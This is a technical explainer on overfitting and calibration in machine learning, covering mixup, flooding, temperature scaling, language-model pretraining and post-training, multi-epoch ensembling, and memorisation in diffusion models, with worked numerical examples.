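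Mixup trains on blends of two examples. It draws a weight a between 0 and 1, blends the inputs into a·x_i + (1 − a)·x_j, and gives the two labels weights a and 1 − a in the loss. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) analyses a version that blends more than two points. At each blended input, the minimiser predicts the average weight of each label over all the blends that produce that input. This average can differ from p(y|x). Suppose the only records are a 40-year-old who survived and an 80-year-old who died. The mixup minimiser gives a 50-year-old a survival probability of 0.75 and a 70-year-old 0.25, whatever their true chances are.

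With many patients and few input dimensions, blends of different pairs overlap and average out some of the label noise. In three or more dimensions, the line segments between different pairs almost never cross. Nearly all the label weight close to a training patient is then on that patient's own label, so an unrestricted minimiser still memorises the training labels. Any improvement must come from limits on how sharply a real network's predictions can change between nearby inputs.

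Flooding sets a floor for the training loss by replacing L_n with |L_n − b| + b. Whenever the loss drops below b, gradient descent pushes it back up. If flooding were applied to the population loss with b equal to the label entropy, p(y|x) would be the only minimiser. On a finite dataset, every predictor with a training loss of b is a minimiser. In the hospital example with b = 0.5, the true probabilities minimise the flooded loss (up to sampling error), but so does a table that gives every recorded outcome a probability of 0.607. The table's expected loss on second outcomes is 0.638, compared with 0.500 for the true probabilities.

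### Temperature scaling

Recalibration leaves the trained network alone and fits a simple map from its outputs to new probabilities, using held-out data. CaPE, by contrast, corrects the probabilities during training. The most common recalibration method is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive number T:

q_T(k|x) = softmax(z(x)/T)_k

We choose the temperature T with the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out examples. A value above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a value below 1 raises it. Rescaling the logits does not change a single network's accuracy.

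Temperature scaling works well when the weight vector points in the right direction but is too long. In the example with one informative measurement and 100,000 irrelevant ones, the model predicted a probability of about 0.98 for each new patient's more likely outcome, when the true probability was 0.8. A temperature of about 2.9 centres these predictions on 0.8. The irrelevant measurements still add some noise, but about two-thirds of the predictions fall between 0.77 and 0.83.

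Recalibration can't separate inputs for which the model gives the same output. Suppose half of all patients have a survival probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, and the two groups are easy to tell apart. A network that predicts the outcome of the most similar training patient with near certainty is right 68% of the time, so temperature scaling lowers its confidence to 0.68.

The predictions are now perfectly calibrated, because 68% of the patients with a prediction of 0.68 survive. But their expected loss is 0.627 nats, compared with 0.500 for the true probabilities. Some patients from each group have identical outputs, so no map applied to the outputs can separate them. The 0.127-nat difference is grouping loss, which more held-out data would not reduce.

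A single temperature also works poorly in some problems with many classes. Chidambaram and Ge study networks that fit every training label, on inputs that could belong to either of two classes with similar probability. Near a training example, such a network gives the recorded class a much higher logit than the other classes, whose logits are all similar. Raising T lowers the confidence in the recorded class, but spreads the freed probability over all the other classes instead of giving it to the one plausible alternative.

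Suppose there are 1,000 classes, two of which have a true probability of 1/2 each, and the network gives equal logits to all classes except the recorded one. The best temperature gives the recorded class a probability of 1/2 and divides the other half equally among the remaining 999. The expected loss is then 4.15 nats, compared with 0.693 for the true probabilities. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the excess loss grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of classes, even if we choose the temperature using the true distribution. The excess loss stays bounded for their version of mixup, under further assumptions about how the classes are arranged.

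Recalibration also needs enough held-out data. Fredsgaard and Schmidt fitted a separate temperature to each of four CIFAR-10 networks before averaging their predictions. In one set-up with only 0.1% of the data held out, the average error rose from 4.1% to 13.7%, with a standard error of 9.6 points, as we would expect if one run in ten had failed completely. Holding out too much data also did harm because it left fewer examples for training.

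### When can no relabelling help?

Temperature scaling is one way to change a model's outputs. More generally, we could use any function κ that replaces each predicted probability v with κ(v). Błasiok and colleagues show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no choice of κ lowers its population loss. This holds for cross-entropy and every other strictly proper loss.

To prove this, we group the inputs by the predictor's output v. If the predictor is calibrated, label 1 occurs with frequency v in each group. Because the loss is proper, no other single prediction for the group has a lower expected loss, and averaging over v gives the result. If the predictor is not calibrated, the true frequency r(v) differs from v for some outputs that occur with positive probability. Setting κ(v) = r(v) then lowers the loss.

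If κ could be any function and every held-out patient had a slightly different output, the κ that best fit the held-out labels would map each output to that patient's label, 0 or 1, so recalibration would also memorise the labels. Błasiok and colleagues therefore restrict κ to functions of the form v + η(v), where η changes by no more than its input does. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared error that any such κ can achieve.

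They compare this gap with the smooth calibration error, which is the largest value of E[(y − f(x))η(f(x))] over functions η that lie between −1 and 1 and satisfy the same limit on how fast they change. They prove that

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error)

Both bounds follow from expanding the squared error after an update η:

E[(y − f − η)²] = E[(y − f)²] − 2E[(y − f)η] + E[η²]

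The last term is never negative, so the reduction is at most 2E[(y − f)η], which gives the upper bound. The lower bound comes from using the update βη, where β = E[(y − f)η]. The middle term lowers the error by 2β² and the last term raises it by at most β², so the reduction is at least β². A gap of 0.01 therefore means a smooth calibration error between 0.005 and 0.1. Similar bounds hold for cross-entropy if κ acts on the logits.

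A restricted model class can leave a gap between predictions and true probabilities even with infinite data. In an example by Błasiok and colleagues, the two labels are equally common. The input x is uniform between −3 and 1 when the label is 0, and between −1 and 3 when it is 1. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 1/2 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest population loss has a slope of about 1.45, so its predictions rise from 0.19 to 0.81 between −1 and 1, where the true probability is 1/2.

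Temperature scaling can't improve this model, because the fitted logistic regression already has the best multiplier for the logit. A more flexible relabelling, which replaces every output below 0.19 with 0, every output above 0.81 with 1, and the rest with 1/2, recovers the true probabilities exactly and lowers the loss from 0.424 to 0.347. The restricted maps can only approximate these jumps. Predicting 1/2 for everyone would also be perfectly calibrated, but its loss is 0.693, far worse than the miscalibrated logistic regression's.

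A deep network can often represent a smooth relabelling of its outputs with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that a well-trained network is calibrated because training would already have found any improvement this simple. They prove a version of this for a model that minimises the population squared error plus λ times a measure of complexity. If the model class includes every allowed relabelling of the model, and relabelling raises the complexity by at most 1, then no allowed relabelling can lower the error by more than λ. A larger reduction would outweigh the added penalty, so the original model would not have been the minimiser.

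This argument requires a low population loss, which a low training loss does not guarantee. A model that has memorised every training label is perfectly calibrated on the training set, and remapping its predictions cannot lower its training loss. Błasiok and colleagues give this as the reason for poor calibration in older image classifiers, which fitted small datasets completely.

### The methods compared

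In *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, Horowitz and Gal (2026) compared several of these methods on images, text and tabular data. They chose each method's settings and training epoch by validation loss, so the cross-entropy baseline also benefits from early stopping. The table gives the test loss before and after temperature scaling.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Label smoothing |
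|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-50) | 0.207 → 0.186 | 0.182 → 0.181 | 0.229 → 0.219 |
| CIFAR-100 (Wide ResNet) | 0.879 → 0.807 | 0.768 → 0.768 | 0.839 → 0.837 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (images) | 1.470 → 1.442 | 1.496 → 1.495 | 1.482 → 1.456 |
| Jannis (tabular) | 0.713 → 0.712 | 0.796 → 0.758 | 0.717 → 0.716 |
| Covertype (tabular) | 0.252 → 0.248 | 0.365 → 0.293 | 0.277 → 0.259 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 0.813 → 0.731 | 0.785 → 0.707 | 0.641 → 0.636 |

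On the two CIFAR datasets, temperature scaling removes most of focal loss's advantage over cross-entropy. On 20 Newsgroups, label smoothing keeps most of its advantage after temperature scaling, because label smoothing also raised accuracy from 76.9% to 83.2%, which temperature scaling cannot do.

On Jannis, where there was little overconfidence to correct, focal loss made calibration worse. The network trained on cross-entropy classified only 70% of examples correctly but was well calibrated, with an ECE of 1.5%. Focal loss raised the ECE to 14.4%, and temperature scaling reduced it only to 5.6%. We would expect this from a loss whose population minimiser is underconfident.

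Horowitz and Gal also tested their own method, which penalises a network for making different predictions for similar training examples. Unlike temperature scaling, it can use other patients' outcomes to correct a prediction, but it introduces bias where similar patients have different true probabilities, such as 0.7 and 0.9. After temperature scaling, it had the lowest loss of the training methods they compared in seven of eight image and tabular settings, including a loss of 0.761 on CIFAR-100 with the Wide ResNet. When they added random errors to 20% or 40% of the training labels, the method had lower ECE than cross-entropy in all four tests, but lower test loss in only one.

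## Do large language models avoid the problem?

Weight decay, label smoothing and recalibration limit the damage from training on the same labels many times. Developers of large language models can often avoid most of this repetition because their datasets can contain trillions of tokens and, as Aitchison notes, developers often have only enough computing power for one epoch. Aitchison argues that one epoch of training descends the population loss instead of the empirical loss, so we should not expect it to cause overfitting.

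### Why a single pass is different

Let w_t be the weights just before a training step, and let (x_t, y_t) be the example used in that step. During the first epoch, w_t depends only on earlier examples. If the examples are independent draws from the true process, the expected loss on the next one is the population loss at the current weights:

E[−log q(y_t|x_t) | w_t] = L(w_t)

The same is true of the gradient. The gradient from one example is noisy, but its average over all the examples that could have come next is exactly the gradient of L, so it is an unbiased estimate.

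By the second epoch, the weights have already moved to fit each example's y_t, so the loss on that example tends to be lower than on a fresh one. The average gradient over the training set is now the gradient of L_n, and following it moves a flexible model towards the memoriser.

In the model with one weight w, each step changes w by η(y − q), where η is the learning rate, y is the label (1 for survival) and q is the predicted probability of label 1. If every step uses a new patient and the true probability of survival is 0.8, the average change is η(0.8 − q), which is zero at q = 0.8. If every step reuses one patient who survived, the change is η(1 − q), which is positive for every finite w.

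This also means the training loss in the first epoch works as a test loss, provided we measure it on each batch before the weights change. If the model became overconfident then, its training loss would rise. From the second epoch on, training loss can fall while population loss rises.

The posterior predictive also minimises an expected population loss, so Aitchison sees no good reason to expect Bayesian methods to reduce overfitting or improve calibration in one-epoch training. The claim is only that such training does not add overfitting, so a short run that starts from an overfitted model may leave it overfitted.

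### Excess loss instead of memorised labels

An unbiased gradient points in the right direction on average, but it does not guarantee that training reaches the minimum of the population loss. Aitchison claims only that gradient descent with a sufficiently small learning rate will find a local optimum of that loss, and the data may run out before it does.

Suppose the one-weight model starts at w = 0 and takes one step per patient with a learning rate of 0.1. After ten patients, its average prediction is about 0.57 and its expected loss is 0.62, compared with 0.54 for the posterior predictive with a uniform prior and 0.500 for the true probability of 0.8. After 1,000 patients, the one-weight model's prediction is close to 0.8, but each new label still moves it, so it fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.04. This fluctuation raises its expected loss about 0.004 nats above the minimum,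 compared with about 0.0005 nats for the Bayesian prediction.

A higher learning rate would help with the first ten patients but make the later fluctuations larger, which is why language-model developers usually lower the rate towards the end of training. The example supports Aitchison's claim about overfitting, because the one-weight model's predictions after ten patients are too cautious rather than too confident. But it also shows that two methods with the same objective can learn different amounts from the same data, so Bayesian averaging could still lower the loss.

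Training for a single epoch does not improve predictions on new data if the model has no way to generalise. If each patient has a separate logit, one epoch changes each logit once and leaves the prediction for every new patient at 0.5. The expected loss on new patients stays at 0.693 however many records the hospital has.

### Duplicated text

The same text can occur many times even in a single epoch. Some repetition is part of the true process. If one in every 10,000 new web pages contains the same software licence, a good model should learn to predict the licence almost word for word, and each new copy is still a fresh draw.

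Aitchison's argument fails when data collection creates the copies. If a web crawler saves one page ten times, the weights already depend on that page by the time training reaches the second copy, so the independence that the argument requires no longer holds.

For the memoriser with a separate logit for each patient, duplicating a record has the same effect as training on it for more epochs. With a learning rate of 1, one copy of a survivor's record raises that patient's predicted survival probability from 0.5 to 0.62. Ten copies raise it to 0.91 and a hundred to 0.99, even if the true probability is 0.8. A model trained for nominally one epoch can therefore still memorise the most duplicated parts of its data.

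### Next tokens and facts

In language model pretraining, the true probability p(y|x) describes how often people continue the text x with y. Suppose that 30% of the texts that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney". A model that recovered the true probabilities would give "Sydney" a probability of 0.3, although the capital is Canberra.

A model can therefore be calibrated about which token comes next but miscalibrated about which answer is correct. The two kinds of calibration agree when the text that follows a question is usually a correct answer, as in a textbook with an answer key.

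OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that, before post-training, GPT-4's probabilities for the answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were correct. The match was much worse after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Aitchison cites the base model's result as evidence that one-epoch training does not overfit. The result is consistent with that argument, but exam questions are a small and unusual part of what a language model predicts.

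*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the test to answers in the model's own words. Many different strings can express the same answer, so the paper groups answers by meaning and compares the probability of each meaning with how often it is correct. Base models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well, and calibration did not depend significantly on size. A small model stores fewer facts than a large one, but it can be just as well calibrated if it spreads its probability over more answers.

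The paper's theory predicts this calibration when a model can easily learn to map a question to the distribution of meanings in its own answers. The idea resembles the post-processing condition for calibration, which holds when no simple correction would improve a well-trained model's predictions. The paper proposes testing whether the mapping is easy to learn by training a small add-on to output the distribution directly. When a model reasons at length before answering, its final answer may be hard to predict from the question alone, so the theory does not predict calibration in that case.

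### Long passages

Calibration on short answers does not guarantee realistic long texts. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared a model's log loss on text that people wrote with the entropy of the model's own text, which is the average of −log q over the tokens it generates. If q were the true distribution p, the two would be equal.

In the survival example, comparing the entropy of a model's prediction with its expected loss can show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. If the true probability is 0.8 and the model predicts 0.99, the entropy is 0.06 nats but the loss is 0.93, so the model is overconfident. If it predicts 0.7, the entropy is 0.61 and the loss is 0.53, so it is underconfident. If it predicts 0.5, both are 0.693, so entropy and loss can be equal even when the model's probabilities are wrong.

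Cao and colleagues tested 19 base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. On human text, the loss per token stayed level or fell slightly as the passage went on. In the models' own text, the entropy per token kept rising, to well above the loss. The base models were therefore underconfident over long passages, the opposite of the overconfidence that memorising labels would cause.

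The likely cause is that small errors accumulate. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of human-written text, but when it generates text, its own earlier tokens become part of the input. One unusual token can make the passage unlike anything in the training data, and the model's predictions then become less certain.

Larger models do not solve this, partly because their training data are finite. A simplified calculation by Cao and colleagues assumes that a model goes off course whenever it generates a token that occurred only once in its training data. If the k-th most common token has a probability proportional to k^(−α), the chance of generating such a token after training on m tokens falls in proportion to m^(1/α − 1). For computer code, α is about 1.5, so ten times as much data roughly halves this chance. For ordinary text, α is close to 1, and more data barely reduce the chance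 because new rare tokens keep appearing.

The experiments roughly agreed with this calculation. The gap between entropy and loss shrank in proportion to model size raised to the power of about −0.3 on code and about −0.05 on the two kinds of ordinary text. However, the agreement rests on only three datasets. The effects of model size and training data are also hard to separate, because most of the model developers have not published their training data.

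Most people do not notice the problem because they use models that produce less varied text. Lowering the sampling temperature or applying instruction tuning (post-training on requests and good responses) reduced the entropy, but both also raised the loss on human text. In the largest instruction-tuned models, the entropy was too low. Cao and colleagues prove that we can in principle match the entropy to the loss without raising the loss, if we can accurately predict how uncertain the rest of a passage will be. Their procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for each position and candidate token.

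### What post-training changes

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measures calibration before and after instruction tuning in six openly available models. It uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and takes each model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. The table compares base models with instruction-tuned versions that receive each question in their usual chat format.

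| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Expected calibration error, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% → 69.1% | 6.6% → 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% → 79.3% | 5.7% → 10.9% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% → 73.0% | 4.3% → 24.2% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% → 83.2% | 4.0% → 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% → 58.1% | 6.2% → 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% → 74.5% | 10.3% → 24.5% |

After instruction tuning, every model was more accurate but worse calibrated. The smaller Gemma model's calibration error is what we would expect if it assigned a probability close to 1 to nearly every answer it chose and was right 58% of the time. The chat format explains little of the increase in calibration error. On average, instruction tuning raised the error by 13.1 percentage points when the tuned models received the same prompts as the base models, and the chat format added another 2.7.

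Miscalibration in large language models is more likely to come from a change of objective than from memorised labels. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three versions of one seven-billion-parameter model. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses, both trained on cross-entropy, were better calibrated than the third version, which also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO) and was significantly miscalibrated.

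DPO trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the one that people preferred relative to the other. A parameter β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. At the optimum with unlimited data, the log-odds of the first response over the second have increased by log(r/(1 − r))/β, where r is the share of people who prefer the first. Suppose the model starts with equal probabilities, 60% of people prefer the first response, and β has the common value of 0.1. The log-odds then become 4.05, and the first response gets 98% of their combined probability. More preference data would not remove this overconfidence, because it is part of the objective.

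Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a tuned model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer, placed either in the user's message or in the model's own response, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how they asked, when the answer appeared as the model's own. The probability that an answer is correct does not depend on where it is placed, so at least one of the two confidence levels must be wrong. Placing the answer in the user's message improved calibration without retraining.

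Base models were poorly calibrated when they had to state their confidence as a percentage, with calibration errors between 17% and 52%. This fits the distinction between tokens and facts, because a base model that writes "90%" is predicting which number would come next in such a text, and people's stated confidence may be poorly calibrated too.

The original problem returns when a model is fine-tuned on cross-entropy for several passes through a small dataset. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models on translation, question answering and mathematics, and tested 12 ways of scoring their confidence. Of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, 112 became worse (43 of them statistically significantly) and 104 became better (47 significantly). Over ten epochs, the largest drop in the scores' quality between consecutive epochs was 0.290, on a scale where 1 is perfect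 and 0 is no better than chance.

The paper calls this measure calibration, but it only tests whether better outputs get higher confidence scores. The results show that how useful a confidence score is can depend on when fine-tuning stops, but they do not show whether the probabilities move towards 0 and 1.

### What happens when the text runs out

Pretraining may not remain a single pass over the text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% each year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. They therefore asked how to train the best model on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text and models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

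With the usual training settings, repeating the text first lowered the validation loss and then raised it, while the training loss kept falling. Increasing the model size also eventually raised the validation loss. Even with the number of epochs tuned for each size, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had a higher validation loss than a 600-million-parameter one.

With much stronger weight decay, the loss kept falling as the models grew. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best values were 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest.

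Such strong decay might help because it shortens the time an update lasts. At each step, the optimiser shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. For the 300-million-parameter model, the highest learning rate was 0.003, and one epoch took about 760 steps. At that rate, a decay of 0.1 leaves about 80% of an update after one epoch, while a decay of 1.6 leaves about 3%. With the stronger decay, most of what the weights retained from a passage has therefore faded before the passage is repeated. Patterns that occur in many passages survive because new examples keep reinforcing them.

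As the learning rate falls towards zero at the end of training, the shrinkage slows and updates last longer. This fits another of Kim and colleagues' observations, that runs with strong weight decay had a higher validation loss for most of training and overtook the others only near the end, so comparing the runs halfway through would have led to the wrong choice.

Kim and colleagues also trained several models independently and averaged their logits, a method called ensembling. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. They estimated such limits by fitting curves to the measured losses and extending them to infinitely many parameters or models.

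| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest validation loss |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best single model | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, one unlimited model | 3.43 (estimated) |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 (estimated) |
| The same, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 (estimated) |
| Unlimited number of unlimited models | 3.17 (estimated) |

The estimated limits are somewhat uncertain because the single-model curve fits three parameters to results from four model sizes. Using different random seeds changed the limit by at most 0.02. An actual ensemble of eight models reached a loss of 3.32, so the advantage of ensembling does not depend on the extrapolation.

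Compared with the best settings for a single model, the best settings for an ensemble used about twice as many epochs and half the weight decay, which made each member more overfitted on its own. The model with the lowest validation loss is therefore not necessarily the best one to use in an ensemble.

Kim and colleagues then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the original text mixed with text generated by the eight-model ensemble, a process called distillation. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained on the original text alone. Evidently, a model of this size could represent better predictions than ordinary training had found, and the 200 million tokens contained enough information to find them.

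Measuring how close any of these models is to the true distribution requires the entropy of text, which is unknown. When Kim and colleagues extended their curves to unlimited data, the loss levelled off between 1.89 and 1.96. If that is the entropy, even the best limit in the table is about 1.2 nats too high. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) fitted similar curves to a different collection of web text, and the loss levelled off at 1.25.

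### Why averaging models helps

Yang and colleagues trained models on between 10 million and 100 million tokens without weight decay. For a model with 85 million parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary), validation loss was lowest after 9 to 14 epochs and then rose. Larger models reached their lowest loss sooner. On 100 million tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 21 for the smallest model to 6 for the largest.

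A dataset does not have a fixed number of useful epochs. Yang and colleagues found that the number fell as the dataset grew, while Kim and colleagues found that it rose. The two groups used different learning-rate schedules, and Kim and colleagues also tuned the weight decay for each dataset, which may explain the difference.

Averaging the logits of four models gave a validation loss 0.16 nats lower than that of a single model twice as wide, which has about as many parameters as the four combined and needs about the same computation. Since the entropy of the text is the same for both, the whole 0.16 nats is a reduction in the average KL divergence from the true distribution. Across six model configurations, averaging beat a larger single model by between 0.12 and 0.20 nats.

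To see why averaging helps, suppose many models train on the same data from different random starting points. We can write each model's error on a new input as b + v. The part b is the average error over all starting points, so it is the same for every model, and v varies from model to model with a mean of zero. If we average the outputs of E models, the expected squared error is

b² + Var(v)/E

Averaging therefore reduces only the part of the error on which the models disagree. For cross-entropy, Yang and colleagues derive a similar formula by expanding the loss around the average logits. With two labels, the disagreement adds approximately

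q(1 − q)s²/(2E)

to the loss, where s² is the variance of the logit between models and q is the probability given by the average logit. If q is 0.8 and s is 1, this is 0.08 nats for a single model and 0.02 for four.

Yang and colleagues checked this by training 20 models on 20 million tokens and averaging different numbers of them. The extra loss from disagreement between models fell approximately as 1/E, where E is the number of models averaged. This loss also grew about tenfold between the first 1,000 steps and the fortieth epoch, so averaging helped more as training continued, and with averaging the best stopping point came later.

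Their theory gives one reason for this growth. In a simplified regression setting without label noise, a single model's error grows as the square root of the training time when the model has as many parameters as examples, which is where the double descent peak occurs. The error shared by all the models stays bounded. The setting uses squared error and fixed random features, so it can suggest a mechanism for language models but not predict the size of the effect.

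Averaging cannot remove an error that every model makes. If all the models memorise the same patient's outcome and give it a probability of 0.999, their average is also 0.999. Averaging helps on new inputs, where the memorised labels affect each model's predictions differently.

An ensemble of this kind only roughly approximates the posterior predictive, partly because it averages logits instead of probabilities. For example, if only two tokens are possible and one model gives a token a probability of 0.99 while another gives it 0.5, averaging their logits gives 0.91 and averaging their probabilities gives 0.75. Even so, the gains are consistent with Aitchison's argument, which allows that Bayesian methods may help when training has to repeat its data.

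### Hundreds of epochs

Training every member of an ensemble from scratch takes a lot of compute. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less, called hyper-epoch pretraining. The researchers trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on only 100 million tokens, and compared their method with an average of eight independent models, each trained for 32 epochs.

The method saves many copies of the model during a few long training runs. Every two epochs, the learning rate rises and then falls. The high rate moves the weights to a new region, the low rate lets them settle, and the program then saves a copy. Weight decay follows the opposite pattern and is strongest when the learning rate is lowest. Two runs of 128 epochs produce 128 copies.

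After a few cycles, each new copy also learns from the one before it. Its loss is then a weighted sum of the ordinary cross-entropy on the recorded tokens and the KL divergence from the previous copy's predictions to its own. Finally, Mandal and colleagues average the copies' probabilities, with weights that minimise the loss on a small set of text held out from training. They were inspired by Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that averages over all computable explanations of the data and favours the simpler ones. Nobody can compute that average, so they choose the weights by performance on the held-out text instead of by simplicity.

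| Method | Total epochs | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight independent models | 256 | 3.048 |
| Hyper-epoch pretraining | 256 | 3.003 |
| Hyper-epoch pretraining, longer runs | 960 | 2.987 |

The new method matched the eight independent models after about 56 epochs in total, or about 67 when it also used only eight copies. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because only its averaging weights could use the extra held-out text. The gains also shrink quickly, with the loss falling by only 0.016 nats between 256 and 960 epochs.

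Even when each copy of the model learns partly from the previous copy's predictions, the minimum still moves towards memorising the training data. Suppose the loss gives equal weight to the recorded token and the previous copy's unsmoothed predictions, and a context occurs only once. If the previous copy gives the recorded token a probability of 0.6, the loss is lowest when the next copy gives it 0.8. If each copy reaches its minimum, the following values are 0.9, 0.95 and so on towards 1. Each copy has a less extreme target than the recorded token alone, but a long enough chain of perfectly trained copies would still memorise that token.

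## Why do image generators not simply reproduce their training data?

An image generator can memorise whole images, and its loss can then fall without limit. A classifier that memorises a label can lower its loss on that example only to zero. But pixel values are usually treated as continuous, so a generator can keep lowering its loss by narrowing the spikes of probability density it places on the training images. For a 32 by 32 pixel grey image, halving a spike's width in every dimension lowers the loss by about 710 nats.

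### A loss with no minimum

A single narrow spike on one training point can make the likelihood infinite. Suppose a model mixes two Gaussians in equal parts, a broad one that covers all the data and a narrow one centred on one training point. The mixture lowers the log-likelihood of every other point by at most 0.693 nats compared with the broad Gaussian alone, while the density at the chosen point grows without limit as the narrow Gaussian shrinks. Kiefer and Wolfowitz described this problem in 1956, according to *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016).

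Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, proved that the likelihood is also unbounded for networks that turn a random code into the mean and variance of a Gaussian, as variational autoencoders do, even with only one hidden unit. The models in their proof are useless as generators, because their density peaks at one training image and falls off equally in every direction. Setting a lower limit on the variance bounds the likelihood. It is also bounded when pixels are binary, since no probability can exceed 1.

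### From noise to images

Diffusion models, which include Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, learn to remove noise from images. Each training step takes an image x_0 and adds Gaussian noise to every pixel:

x = x_0 + σε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise and σ is the noise level, which ranges from almost zero to high enough to hide the picture completely. Many models also shrink the image as they add noise, but this only rescales the formulas. The network receives the noisy image x and the noise level σ, and outputs an estimate D(x, σ) of the clean image x_0. Its loss is ‖D(x, σ) − x_0‖². Some networks predict the noise instead, which is equivalent because x_0 = x − σε.

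To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise, computes D, moves part of the way towards it, lowers σ and repeats.

This squared error is related to log-likelihood through the score, the gradient of the log density of noisy images. At any noisy image x, the score equals (E[x_0|x] − x)/σ², so a network that predicts the average clean image also gives the score. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard bound on the KL divergence from the slightly blurred true distribution to the generated one. With a suitable weighting of noise levels, this divergence is at most the total squared error of the score plus a term for starting at pure noise. The population denoising loss differs from this error only by a constant. Training often gives low noise levels less weight than the bound requires, which weakens the connection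 between the training loss and log-likelihood.

### The denoiser that minimises the training loss

With n training images x_1, …, x_n, any of them could have produced a given noisy input x. The density of x given x_i is proportional to exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2σ²), so the training loss at x is proportional to

Σ_i w_i(x) ‖D − x_i‖², with w_i(x) = exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−‖x − x_j‖²/2σ²)

The derivative with respect to D is 2 Σ_i w_i(x)(D − x_i). The weights sum to one, so the derivative is zero at

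D(x, σ) = Σ_i w_i(x) x_i

The best denoiser for the training set is a weighted average of the training images, and *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (2023) gives a short proof. By Bayes' rule, the weight w_i(x) on training image x_i is the posterior probability that x_i produced the noisy input x, if every training image was equally likely beforehand. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore calls this average an empirical posterior mean. With unlimited data, the best denoiser is the posterior mean under the true distribution. The error on a finite dataset therefore comes from the prior, which gives zero probability to every image outside the training set.

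In high dimensions, one weight is nearly always close to 1. If two grey images of 32 by 32 pixels typically differ by 0.2 per pixel, and we add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the first, the noise in each pixel is five times as large as the difference. But the evidence adds up over 1,024 pixels, so the first image typically gets about e^20 times the weight of the second.

### Two training points on a line

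Suppose the training set is −1 and +1. The formula simplifies to D(x, σ) = tanh(x/σ²). We start at x = 2 with noise level σ = 4, and at each step halve σ and move x halfway to D. The last column gives x/(1 + σ²), the correct denoiser at the same position if the true distribution is a standard Gaussian.

| Noise level σ | Position x | Denoiser fitted to −1 and +1 | Correct denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
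| 4 | 2.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The final step removes the remaining noise and puts x at 1.00, a training point. Starting from −2 would lead to −1. With the correct denoiser and small steps, the same start would lead to 0.49, a new value.

The two denoisers agree at high noise, and by σ = 0.25 the path is already heading for +1, so memorisation must set in at noise levels in between. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) likewise attributes memorisation in diffusion models to a middle range of noise levels.

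### Can a model fit the training set and still generate well?

Farghly and colleagues prove that a diffusion model cannot have both a training loss near its minimum and a low population loss, unless the number of training images grows exponentially with the dimension d' of the data. This dimension is the number of independent ways in which the images vary, and it can be much smaller than d, the number of pixel values.

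The proof starts from the triangle inequality. If the learned score is close to both the true score and the score of the noisy training set, those two scores must be close to each other. Farghly and colleagues apply this to distributions for a network that depends on the data. A training loss near its minimum makes the generated images resemble slightly blurred training images, and a low population loss makes them resemble slightly blurred fresh images. If both losses are this low, the two blurred distributions must overlap heavily.

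But the blurred training set has nearly all its probability within a distance of about σ√d of some training image. The true distribution can overlap with it only if n balls of roughly that radius cover much of the true distribution as well. The share of images within a small distance r of a typical one shrinks like r^d', so the number of balls needed grows exponentially with d'. The theorem gives

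n ≥ (8σ√d)^(−d'/2)

where σ is a low noise level set by how closely the model fits. If 8σ√d is 0.1 and d' is 20, this requires ten billion images.

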